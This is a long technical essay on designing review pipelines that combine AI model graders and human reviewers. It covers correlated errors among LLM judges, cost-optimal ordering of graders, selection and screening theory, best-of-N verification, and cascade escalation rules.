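Two studies from 2026 measured $r$ directly, although they pooled all errors instead of separating misses from false flags. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items and used the majority label from 100 human annotators as the reference. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.98% expected from independent votes.

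Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent graders,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r},$$

which gives 2.18 for the nine models. However many are added, the figure can't exceed $1/r$, or about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on this dataset and better on two others.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If these models missed defects in the same pattern, a second model would catch about 40% of the defects the first one missed, even though it would catch 92% of all defects.

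Averages of this kind fully describe the overlap in errors only when there are two graders. Suppose three graders each have A's miss rate and every pair correlates at 0.4. A majority vote could miss as few as 52 of the 500 defects if all three tend to fail together, or as many as 148 if different pairs fail on different defects. Hossain and colleagues produced a case like this by changing the reference labels so that a group of judges with a shared bias failed together. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

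Wrong reference labels can also make graders appear to share errors, because graders who all answer correctly will be marked wrong together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* includes a question on which all four models chose D and the answer key listed B. Labeling errors probably don't explain the larger results. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their labels, the average correlation among their ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, although random flips are a gentler test than systematically wrong labels.

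*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gave 224 problems to twelve models and found that different models' programs failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) had five models review 150 code samples. None of the five found anything in 19 of the samples, and adding a second model's findings to the first's added more false alarms than new bugs.

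### Developer, architecture and capability

Many teams try to avoid shared errors by buying graders from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated how much this helps by regressing how often two models agreed on wrong answers against features of the pair. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by 2.2 points, while making both models one standard deviation more accurate raised it by about 13.5. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models, comparing only those from different developers, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

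Among current graders, the developer matters even less. Hossain and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of graders from 2.18 to 1.93. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors on rough numerical estimates correlated at about 0.65 across 105 pairs of small models, and that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

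Mixing strong and weak models did reduce the overlap in errors. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors by frontier models and by small open-weight models correlated at only 0.07. The small models were right just 66% of the time, but by the formula above, one of them would catch about 55% of a frontier model's misses, compared with 40% for a second frontier model. It would also flag about a third of good items. A majority vote over the mixed group was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies, so a small model is worth adding only where misses do serious harm and false flags do little.

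The developer seems to matter more when the grader is checking a model's own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models, having them check their own and each other's solutions to problems from nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted solutions that were correct, minus the share of all solutions that were correct. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when a model from another family checked them. Stronger models were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or another model in the same family. If one company's model writes the code changes, these results favour using another company's model as grader A.

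*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring a conditional catch rate for code review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted 150 errors in them. A fresh session of the same model found 56. Of the 94 it missed, another session of that model found 8 (9%), while GPT-5.4 found 29 (31%). GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors, so its misses correlated with the first reviewer's at about 0.31.

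Part of that advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. Song also notes that the first same-model session was the most successful of three, which left fewer errors for a second session to add. Song adds that nobody checked the automated matching of findings to planted errors by hand.

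### Prompts, votes and tests

Giving the same model different instructions does little to make its errors more independent. When Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the labels, the effective number of graders stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. In one text-labelling task in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the pairs of graders whose errors overlapped most were the same model given different prompts.

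More sophisticated ways of combining votes don't help much either. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy and estimating each one's error pattern statistically. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved.

Running code gives a grader evidence that reading it does not, but someone has to decide what the correct output is. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models reflected the models' own error patterns, while human programmers' errors were more widely spread. A model that misreads a requirement when writing code may misread it again when writing the test.

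A related approach is to run several programs and compare their outputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a missile-launch program from one specification. AI agents wrote 48 versions that passed an initial screen, and each version ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority votes among three versions still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 to 131, though independent versions would have left less than one. The researchers trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a test written from the same specification could easily have the same problems.

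### Models and people

People also make the same mistakes as each other. In the 1986 experiment, the programmers' failures coincided far more often than expected by chance, although the programmers worked at two universities and did not communicate. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent graders, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison probably overstates how independent the people are, because the reference label was the human majority, so a mistake that most people made could not count as a mistake.

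When a pipeline puts H after A, the overlap that matters is between the model's mistakes and the person's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared models and people on everyday reasoning problems and found that they often fail on the same items, sometimes when a single changed word reverses the right answer. In 15 of 22 combinations of category and prompt format, one model's responses matched individual people's responses about as well as people's responses matched each other. Everyday reasoning differs greatly from code review, where a person may know things about the system that the model was never shown. A person who sees A's verdict first may also copy it, which would add to the overlap.

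None of these studies measured how often a person catches code defects that a model missed. If A's and H's misses correlated at 0.56, as the errors of the three frontier models studied by Hossain and colleagues did, H would catch about 56% of what A missed. Paying H to check A's passes would then be the cheapest choice only when $m$ was between about $1,685 and $1,737.

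## The order in which graders see the work

A pipeline can send changes to either A or H first. If each grader's error rates stay fixed and neither receives the other's verdict, the order doesn't affect the final decisions, even when A and H tend to miss the same defects.

The order does change the cost. Under all-must-pass, grading costs $86,700 if A goes first, as found earlier. If H goes first, H reads every change for $100,000 and A reads the 9,075 changes that H passed for $181.50, so the same decisions cost $100,181.50.

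### Price per flag and price per pass

Swapping the two graders gives a general rule. Let $C_A$ and $C_H$ be their prices per change, and let $g_A$ and $g_H$ be the shares of incoming changes they flag, rightly or wrongly. Under all-must-pass, the second grader reads only what the first passed. The average cost of grading a change is therefore $C_A + (1-g_A)C_H$ with A first and $C_H + (1-g_H)C_A$ with H first. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when $g_A C_H > g_H C_A$, which is the same as

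$$\frac{C_A}{g_A} < \frac{C_H}{g_H}.$$

Each side is a grader's cost per flagged change. A flags 13.5% of the changes and H flags 9.25%, so a flag costs about $0.15 from A and about $108 from H.

Under any-may-pass, a pass ends the review and a flag sends the change to the next grader, so the designer divides each grader's price by the share of changes that grader passes. Each pass costs about $0.02 with A and $11.02 with H, so A should again go first.

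The two versions of the rule can give different orders when prices are closer. Under all-must-pass, A should go first if it costs less than about $14.59 a change. Under any-may-pass, the limit is about $9.53. If A cost $12, it should go before H when both must pass a change, and after H when a pass from either is enough. At the $15 to $25 that Anthropic gives as the average price of an automated review, a program with A's error rates should follow the $10 person under either rule.

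A false flag ends the review just as a correct one does, so a team can find the cheapest order for two graders without knowing how accurate they are. It only needs to take a sample of incoming changes and count how many each grader flags. Accuracy matters earlier, when the team decides whether to use both graders and under which rule.

Engineers worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to software. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes the factory version, in which an item must pass every test at final inspection and testing stops at the first failure. Mitten published the ordering rule in 1960. Ünlüyurt's 2025 review of the field, *Sequential testing problem*, cites a 1972 paper by Butterworth for both the version where an item must pass every test and the version where passing any one test is enough. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative)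 k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists other names for the same problem, including pipelined filter ordering, selection ordering and satisficing search.

The rule extends to any number of graders whose verdicts are independent. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove this by swapping adjacent filters. A swap doesn't affect how many items reach the pair or how many leave it, so only the cost of the pair changes. If two adjacent filters are in the wrong order, swapping them saves money, and repeated swaps lead to the cheapest sequence.

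Paranjape and colleagues at Meta also compared the rule with two common shortcuts in 500 simulations of 50 filters each. Putting the cheapest filter first always cost more than the optimal order, though by a fairly steady amount. The extra cost of putting the strictest filter first was much less predictable and occasionally very high. The simulated filters were designed to be independent, so these results illustrate the theorem but don't show how well it fits real pipelines.

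For voting rules between the two extremes, the designer uses both ratios. If the pipeline accepts a change once two of three graders pass it, the designer ranks the graders by price per flag and by price per pass, lowest first, and starts with a grader in the top two on both lists. There is always at least one. According to Ünlüyurt's review, this approach minimizes expected cost when the verdicts are independent.

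### Three or more graders

Verdicts on real changes are rarely independent in the sense the theorem requires. Even if A and H make unrelated mistakes, both flag defective changes more often than sound ones, so H is less likely to flag a change that A has passed. H flags 9.25% of all changes but only about 6% of those A passed, because A has already removed most of the defective ones. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) makes a similar point about the test suites used to decide whether a company may release a model. Differences in overall quality can make tests look correlated across a population of good and bad models.

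With two graders, this is harmless because the cost depends only on how many changes the first grader sends on. With three graders, the number of changes that reach the last one depends on how the first two graders' verdicts overlap, so the simple rule can pick the wrong order.

Suppose all changes must pass A and two human specialists, R and S, who each charge $10. R catches 90% of defects and flags 1% of sound changes. S catches 20% of defects and flags 4% of sound changes. Of the 10,000 incoming changes, R would flag 545 and S would flag 480, so the rule gives the order A, R, S. But A catches 400 of the 500 defects, which leaves R little to find. Of the 8,650 changes A passes, R would flag about 176 and S would flag 362.

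| Order | Cost of grading |
|---|---|
| A, R, S | $171,445 |
| A, S, R | $169,580 |

The mistake costs about 1% here, and would cost more if the graders' verdicts overlapped more. The designer can avoid it by recalculating the price per flag after each stage. Once A is in place, the designer compares R and S on the changes A passed, where S has the lower price per flag.

Recalculating in this way is a greedy method. It makes the best choice at each step without looking further ahead, so it doesn't always find the cheapest order. Ünlüyurt's review reports that the general problem with dependent verdicts is NP-complete, so no one knows a fast way to solve every large case. It also cites a method whose cost never exceeds four times the minimum. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) describes a related covering problem in which the greedy method has the same guarantee,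 and no fast method can have a better one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

These limits matter little for a pipeline with a few graders. Three graders can work in only six orders and four graders in 24. A team can have every grader judge the same sample of changes, then use the recorded verdicts to calculate what each order would have cost. It needs to repeat this when the mix of changes shifts. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) studies settings in which the operator has to learn the correlations between tests along the way.

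### How strict each level should be

If a team can adjust its graders' standards, the order also affects how strict each grader should be. Koh (1992), in *Variable Evaluation Costs and the Design of Fallible Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, showed that when every evaluation costs money, standards should become less strict at higher levels in a hierarchy but stricter at higher levels in a polyarchy.

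Koh (1994), in *Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, proves this for any number of managers. Each manager sees a noisy signal of a project's quality and approves the project if the signal is above a cutoff. Suppose a later manager in a hierarchy has a higher cutoff than an earlier one, and the two exchange cutoffs. A project still has to clear the same set of cutoffs, so its chance of acceptance doesn't change. But the earlier manager is now stricter and rejects more projects before they reach later managers. The organisation therefore pays for fewer evaluations, so the original arrangement can't have been the best.

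In one example, two equally skilled people each charge $10 per change they review. One is strict, catching 90% of defects and flagging 20% of sound changes. The other is lenient, catching 70% and flagging 5%. If both must pass a change, 15 defects get through and 2,280 sound changes are rejected in either order. Putting the strict person first saves $15,250, because the second person then reads 7,650 changes instead of 9,175. Under an any-may-pass rule, where one approval is enough, putting the lenient person first saves the same amount.

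Koh gives a second reason for relaxing standards at higher levels of a hierarchy. Later managers see only projects that others have approved, so the projects are better on average and the managers can be more lenient. This reason is weaker, because the first manager can also be lenient, knowing that others will check any approval. If evaluations had no cost, swapping two managers' cutoffs would not change the decisions, so neither order would be better.

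Koh's managers are equally able and cost the same, so the result doesn't determine whether A should be stricter than H, but part of the reasoning still applies. Under all-must-pass, a false flag from A wastes $20 of work, but it saves H's $10 fee, and H would have rejected the change 5% of the time anyway, so the net cost is $9. A team that sets A's threshold as if every false flag cost $20 will make A too lenient. H's false flags save no later grading, so they cost the full $20.

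### Choosing the best few

The order of graders affects only the cost of review if any number of changes may pass, but it can also affect the quality of the changes selected if the team wants a fixed number of winners. Ficco and Karamychev (2005), in *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures*, study this second kind of choice, such as a firm filling a single vacancy.

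Ficco and Karamychev prove that the more accurate of two graders should go first. In their model, the first grader judges every candidate and forwards some of them to the second, who picks one. Each candidate is either good or bad, and each grader's verdict is right with a fixed probability. The second grader doesn't know the first grader's verdicts.

Suppose the candidates are answers from a language model, half of them good, and the two graders have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is good after each pair of verdicts:

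| Verdict of the 0.9 grader | Verdict of the 0.7 grader | Chance the answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 95% |
| Pass | Flag | 79% |
| Flag | Pass | 21% |
| Flag | Flag | 5% |

If the 0.9 grader goes first, it can forward only the answers it passes, or all of them if it passes none. This doesn't reduce the chance of choosing a correct answer, because an answer the 0.9 grader passes is always more likely to be correct than one it flags, whatever the 0.7 grader's verdict. Every answer that reaches the 0.7 grader has the same first verdict, so the 0.7 grader doesn't need to see it. Choosing any answer the 0.7 grader passes gives the best available pair of verdicts.

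Every forwarding policy has a drawback if the 0.7 grader goes first. If it forwards only the answers it passes, the 0.9 grader may flag all of them, leaving the pipeline with a 21% answer when it may have discarded a 79% one. If it also forwards some answers it flagged, the 0.9 grader may pass both a 95% answer and a 79% one, with no way to tell them apart.

With two answers to choose from, the selected answer is good 71.8% of the time if the 0.9 grader goes first. If the 0.7 grader goes first and forwards answers in the best possible way, the figure is 70%. The 0.9 grader alone would also achieve 70%, so the 0.7 grader adds nothing when it goes first.

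In longer chains, putting the most accurate grader first avoids any loss only if its pass outweighs flags from all the later graders combined. A verdict from a grader with 0.9 accuracy changes the odds by a factor of 9, and one from a grader with 0.7 accuracy changes them by a factor of 2.33. Two later graders at 0.7 can change the odds by a factor of 5.4, which isn't enough to overturn a first verdict at 0.9. Three can change them by a factor of 12.7, so the first grader might discard an answer that the others would have correctly rescued.

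Ficco and Karamychev leave out the cost of grading, and acknowledge that including it could reverse their advice. More accurate graders usually cost more, and they have fewer candidates to read if they come later. H would charge $1,000 to read all 100 model answers, but only $100 to read ten that A had shortlisted. That saving may justify a small loss in quality.

The loss is also avoidable. Ficco and Karamychev show that order has no effect on quality if the second grader can use the first grader's verdicts. Showing A's verdicts to H might influence H's judgement, but a pipeline can get the same benefit by recording A's verdict on each answer, letting H judge the shortlist independently, and combining the two verdicts afterwards.

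### When a better second test lowers quality

Throwing away earlier scores wastes a grader's work and can also make the final selection worse. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, give an example in which adding a more accurate second test has this effect.

A government has enough of a preventive treatment for 5% of the population and wants to give it to the people at highest risk. Risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A basic test measures it with an error of up to 1/4 in either direction, and all errors in that range are equally likely. The government could treat the 5% with the highest scores. Or it could shortlist the top 10%, give them a better test with an error of up to 1/5, and treat the half who score highest on the second test. Lagziel and Lehrer show that the average risk of the people treated is lower with two tests than with the basic test alone.

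Working through the example gives the following averages:

| How the 5% are chosen | Their average risk |
|---|---|
| Basic test only | 0.925 |
| Basic test for a 10% shortlist, then the better test alone | 0.922 |
| Better test only, given to everyone | 0.933 |
| Basic test for a 10% shortlist, then both scores together | 0.936 |
| A test with no error | 0.975 |

The difference between the first two rows is small, but the two-stage procedure also costs more. The gap widens when fewer places are available. If the government can treat only 3% and shortlists 6%, the averages are 0.942 with the basic test alone and 0.935 with two stages. In that case the one-stage procedure is better throughout the range, because the share of selected people above any given level of risk is at least as large as with two stages.

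Lagziel and Lehrer attribute the loss to the first stage, where the government has to lower the bar on the basic test so that the better test has people to choose from. Someone with a risk as low as about 0.695 can then receive treatment, whereas the minimum with the basic test alone is 0.776. The better test is also less useful on the shortlist than it would be on the whole population, because shortlisted people differ in risk by at most 0.32, while the test's errors span a range of 0.4.

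But the lower bar does harm only because the second stage ignores the basic test's scores, so someone who barely made the shortlist competes on equal terms with the top scorer. If the government kept both scores, the second test could never make the result worse on average, because the government could always treat the people who did best on the basic test. Using both scores in the best way raises the average to 0.936, slightly higher than giving everyone the better test, even though only a tenth of the population takes it.

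The effect reverses when most candidates are accepted. In the same example, two stages are better than one if treatment is available for more than about 70% of the population. The task is then to exclude the few people at lowest risk, and a second test gives another chance to find them. Code review usually resembles this case. When A and H must both pass a change, the pipeline accepts about 81% of changes.

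A long series of stages also helps, even if no test is better than the first. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the selection approaches perfection as the number of stages grows, provided each stage removes only a small share of the candidates. Selecting 5% in 20 equal stages, for example, would mean keeping about 86% of the remaining candidates at each stage. A weak candidate is unlikely to be lucky 20 times. This process would take an average of 6.8 gradings per candidate. The errors at each stage would also have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if the same model were asked the same question 20 times.

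### Picking one of many model answers

This selection problem arises when a language-model pipeline generates several answers to a question and returns one. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes two common methods. In best-of-N selection, a checker scores N answers and the pipeline returns the highest-scoring one. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the pipeline returns the most frequent answer. Majority voting needs no checker, but it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong.

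Generating more answers raises the probability that at least one is right, which researchers call coverage. If each answer is right with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the coverage of $N$ answers is $1-(1-\alpha)^N$. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that coverage becomes accuracy only with a checker that can reliably identify a right answer. Proof assistants can do this for formal mathematics, but most fields have no such checker. Even a program that passes its tests may be wrong. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) accepts a program as correct only if it passes both public and private tests, and treats the public tests alone as a weaker checker.

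*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much accuracy an unreliable checker loses. A small model answered school mathematics problems, getting 20.9% right on a single attempt. The researchers then had a checker choose among 32 answers to each problem, and flipped a share of its verdicts at random:

| Method | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
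| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |

A checker that was right 90% of the time lost almost half of the gain from having 32 answers. One that was right 70% of the time did much worse than a majority vote. A checker that looked only at the format of an answer scored 21.3%, no better than choosing at random. The model was small and the problems easy by current standards, but the same loss could occur wherever wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

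The size of the loss depends on the checker's error rates. Suppose the checker passes right answers with probability $p_1$ and wrong ones with probability $p_2$, and the pipeline returns one of the passed answers at random, or nothing if none passes. The chance that it returns a right answer is

$$\frac{\alpha p_1}{\alpha p_1 + (1-\alpha)p_2}\left[1-\bigl(1-\alpha p_1-(1-\alpha)p_2\bigr)^N\right].$$

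The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front is the share of passed answers that are right, which more sampling can't improve. If 20% of the answers are right and A is the checker, that share is 53%. The pipeline returns a right answer 18% of the time with one sample, 43% with four and 53% with 16. Coverage with 16 samples is 97%, so A's errors cause nearly all of the remaining failures.

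*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much the success rate falls when a checker passes wrong answers. The bound is the number of samples, N, times the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer. With ten samples, a checker that passes one wrong answer in 1,000 lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point. For A, which passes one in five, the bound is too loose to be useful beyond the first few samples.

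Results are worse on real problems because they vary in difficulty. With a 10% error rate and a uniform 20.9% chance of a right answer, the formula gives a ceiling of about 70%, well above the 53.1% measured in the experiment. On 22.8% of the real problems, none of the 32 answers was right, so any answer the checker passed was wrong. Extra sampling is harmful on such problems if the pipeline could otherwise return nothing. With A as the checker, the pipeline returns a wrong answer to a problem the model can't solve 20% of the time with one sample and 97% with 16.

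Misses matter more than false flags because the pipeline can generate another answer to replace a right one that the checker rejected. Cutting A's miss rate from 20% to 10% would raise the ceiling from 53% to 69%, while doubling its false-flag rate from 10% to 20% would lower the ceiling only from 53% to 50%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a widely used automatic marking script that searches for the words "The answer is" and marks many correct answers wrong because they are phrased differently. This is a serious flaw in a script that measures a model's accuracy, but it would do less damage in one that filters a large number of samples, provided that some right answers use the expected wording.

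A good checker can be much more accurate than a majority vote. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained checker on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On problems where the 32 sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the checker 3.1%. Excluding problems where no sampled answer was right makes sense for comparing selection methods, but a deployed pipeline would encounter those problems too.

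Adding a person after the automated checker can raise the ceiling further. Suppose the model keeps generating answers until one passes every check, and 20% of its answers are right:

| Checks | Returned answers that are right | H's fees per question |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 53% | $0 |
| H alone | 70% | $37 |
| A, then H on what A passes | 91% | $18 |

Putting A first halves H's fees because H no longer reads most of the wrong answers. The 91% figure depends on A and H making independent mistakes. If their misses correlated at 0.3, the figure would fall to about 79%.

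Picking the highest-scoring answer carries another risk, because a stricter cutoff on noisy scores can lower the average quality of what gets through. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) shows this with the example of a journal that receives papers whose true grades are C+ (10%), B− (40%), B+ (40%) and A− (10%). Referees grade 80% of papers correctly and the rest two steps too high or too low. If the editor publishes only papers graded A or above, four-fifths of them are really B+ papers that were graded too high. If the editor also accepts papers graded A−, most of the published papers really are A−. The share of submissions published rises from 5% to 13%, and the average quality of published papers rises too.

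This can't happen if a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality, but that may not be true when the checker is a language model. If a few wrong answers exploit a weakness in the checker and receive its highest scores, generating more answers makes it more likely that one of these wrong answers is selected. Error rates measured on all the answers that pass won't reveal the problem. Pollanen likewise cautions that the reliability of a typical model that passes a set of tests is not the reliability of a winner chosen from those that passed. A team that returns the top-scoring answer should measure how often that answer is right.

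Checking the same answer repeatedly is cheaper than hiring a person, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that a judge fooled by an answer once tends to be fooled again. The effect of repeated checks depends on how the pipeline combines them. Suppose 30% of wrong answers each fool A two-thirds of the time and the rest never do, which gives A's usual miss rate of 20%. A majority vote over many checks would pass nearly every right answer and all of the wrong answers that can fool A, lowering the ceiling from 53% to 45%. Requiring an answer to pass all three of three checks would instead raise the ceiling to 67%, if A's false flags on right answers were independent across checks.

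## Passing uncertain cases to a better grader

A grader that answers only pass or flag gives the same answer for a change it barely passed as for one in which it found no faults. If A also reported its confidence, the pipeline could accept the clear passes, reject the clear flags and send H only the changes in between. In such a chain of graders, called a cascade, each grader decides the cases it is confident about and escalates the rest.

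### Discarding easy cases cheaply

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a classic cascade for finding faces in photographs. The detector slid a small window across each image at many positions and sizes, and classified every window as a face or background. The 130 test images produced about 75 million windows but contained only 507 faces, so almost all of the work was rejecting background. A detector that examined every window thoroughly would have been too slow for video.

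The face detector in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) has 38 stages. Each stage compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a window of the image, then either discards the window or sends it to the next stage. A window counts as a face only if it passes all 38. The first stage measures two features and discards about half of the background windows. The second measures ten and discards 80%. Both keep nearly every face, because Viola and Jones lowered each stage's threshold until it almost never missed one. Later stages may correct a false alarm, but they can't recover a face that an earlier stage discarded.

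If stage $i$ detects a share $d_i$ of the faces that reach it and wrongly keeps a share $f_i$ of the background that reaches it, the rates for the whole cascade of $K$ stages are

$$D = \prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i, \qquad F = \prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i.$$

Ten stages that each detect 99% of faces and keep 30% of the background would together detect $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of the faces and keep $0.3^{10}$ of the background, or about six windows in a million. Each stage can therefore be quite poor at recognising background, as long as it keeps nearly all the faces. Ten stages with A's catch rate of 80% would find only 11% of the faces.

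Multiplying the rates works only if each rate is measured on the windows that reach that stage. Background that has survived several stages looks more like a face than typical background, so later stages raise more false alarms at the same detection rate. Viola and Jones therefore trained each stage on the background that earlier stages had wrongly kept. Measuring all ten stages on random windows and multiplying the results would probably give a false alarm rate far below the cascade's actual rate.

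The cascade is fast because it rejects most windows in the early stages. In the ten-stage example, a background window goes through an average of 1.43 stages. The real detector contains about 6,060 features but computed an average of only ten per window in the 2001 version and eight in the 2004 version. It was about 15 times faster than the fastest earlier detector the researchers knew of. In another test, a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times faster.

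A pipeline in which H checks what A flags is a two-stage cascade of the same kind. The catch rates multiply to 72% and the false-flag rates to 0.5%, which gives the 140 misses and 47.5 wrongful rejections found earlier. By Viola and Jones's standard, A is a bad first stage because it misses a fifth of the defects, and H never reviews those. If the team could lower A's threshold so that A flagged 99% of defective changes and 50% of sound ones, H would read 5,245 changes instead of 1,350, and the pipeline would cost $57,400 plus 54.5$m$. It would miss slightly more defects than H alone for about half the fixed cost, and it would be cheaper than any of the earlier designs when $m$ was between about $840 and $1,278.

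### When to escalate

A face detector's stages have two options, but a grader that reports a probability gives the pipeline a third, which is to escalate uncertain cases. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, refusals and correct readings to work out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to identify one. Chow called a refusal "rejection", but it corresponds to escalation in a review pipeline.

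Suppose there are two classes, both kinds of error carry the same penalty, and the penalty for a refusal is a fraction $t$ of that. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule for this case as two thresholds. The machine classifies a case when the probability of the first class is below $t$ or above $1-t$, and refuses when it is in between. With $t$ = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the machine only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on.

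Code review differs in that the two errors have different costs and the grader who receives the escalated cases also makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a change is defective, given everything A reports about it. The expected losses are:

- Accepting costs $pm$, because a defective change does $m$ dollars of damage.
- Rejecting costs $20(1-p)$, because a sound change wastes $20 of work.
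- Escalating costs $10 + 0.1pm + 0.05 \times 20(1-p)$, which is H's fee plus the expected cost of H's misses and false flags.

With $m = \$2{,}000$, these become $2{,}000p$, $20-20p$ and $11+199p$. Escalating is cheaper than accepting when $p$ is above 11/1,801, or about 0.6%, and cheaper than rejecting when $p$ is below 9/219, or about 4.1%. H should see the changes whose $p$ is between those two limits.

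| Chance of a defect | Accept | Reject | Escalate to H | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $6.00 | $19.94 | $11.60 | Accept |
| 1% | $20.00 | $19.80 | $12.99 | Escalate |
| 3% | $60.00 | $19.40 | $16.97 | Escalate |
| 10% | $200.00 | $18.00 | $30.90 | Reject |
| 50% | $1,000.00 | $10.00 | $110.50 | Reject |

In the last row, H is worth asking only about changes to which A assigns a 96% to 99.4% probability of being sound, so sending people the model's most uncertain cases can be a mistake. A's uncertainty is greatest for a change with a 50% chance of being defective. Rejecting that change costs $10 on average, while asking H costs over $100, mostly because H misses one defect in ten.

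In general, if H has price $C$, catch rate $c$ and false-flag rate $f$, and wrongly rejecting a sound change costs $L$, the limits are

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{C+fL}{cm+fL}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{(1-f)L-C}{(1-f)L+(1-c)m}.$$

Both limits fall as $m$ rises. The band runs from 12% to 31% when a miss costs $100, and from 0.12% to 0.88% when it costs $10,000. H's errors mainly affect the upper limit. A person who charged $10 and never made a mistake would be worth consulting on any change between 0.5% and 50%. If H charged more than $19 a change, the upper limit would drop below zero, and rejecting a doubtful change would always be cheaper than having H read it.

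Within the band, H's verdict always decides the outcome. At the upper limit, a pass from H lowers the chance of a defect from 4.1% to about 0.45%, which is low enough to accept the change. At the lower limit, a flag from H raises the chance of a defect from 0.6% to about 10%, which is high enough to reject the change.

The same rule explains when it was worth having H check one of A's two piles. The flagged pile is in the band only while $m$ is below about $114, and the passed pile enters it when $m$ reaches about $1,056.

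A probability lets the pipeline divide those piles further. Suppose A's 8,650 passes consist of 6,000 confident ones, 18 of them defective (0.3%), and 2,650 hesitant ones, 82 of them defective (3.1%). With $m$ = $2,000, the rule accepts the confident passes, sends the hesitant ones to H and rejects everything A flagged:

| Design | Changes H reads | Defects missed | Total cost, errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
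| A alone | 0 | 100 | $219,200 |
| H checks everything A passes | 8,650 | 10 | $134,250 |
| H checks only A's hesitant passes | 2,650 | 26.2 | $100,668 |

The cascade misses 16 more defects than full checking does. Those misses cost about $32,000, but the cascade saves $60,000 in H's fees, and H wrongly flags fewer sound changes.

### When the first grader's confidence is enough

The band assumes that H is equally reliable on every change. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best rule without this assumption. They consider two classifiers whose errors all cost the same, and a price $k$ for running the second. For an item $x$, the cascade should escalate when

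$$P(\text{second is right} \mid x) - P(\text{first is right} \mid x) > k.$$

So the decision depends on both classifiers. If the pipeline has a limit on the share of items it can escalate, rather than a price, some value of $k$ gives the same rule. But the pipeline can't observe the second classifier's confidence without running it, and the purpose of the rule is to avoid running it on every item. Most cascades therefore use only the first classifier's confidence and escalate when it falls below a threshold.

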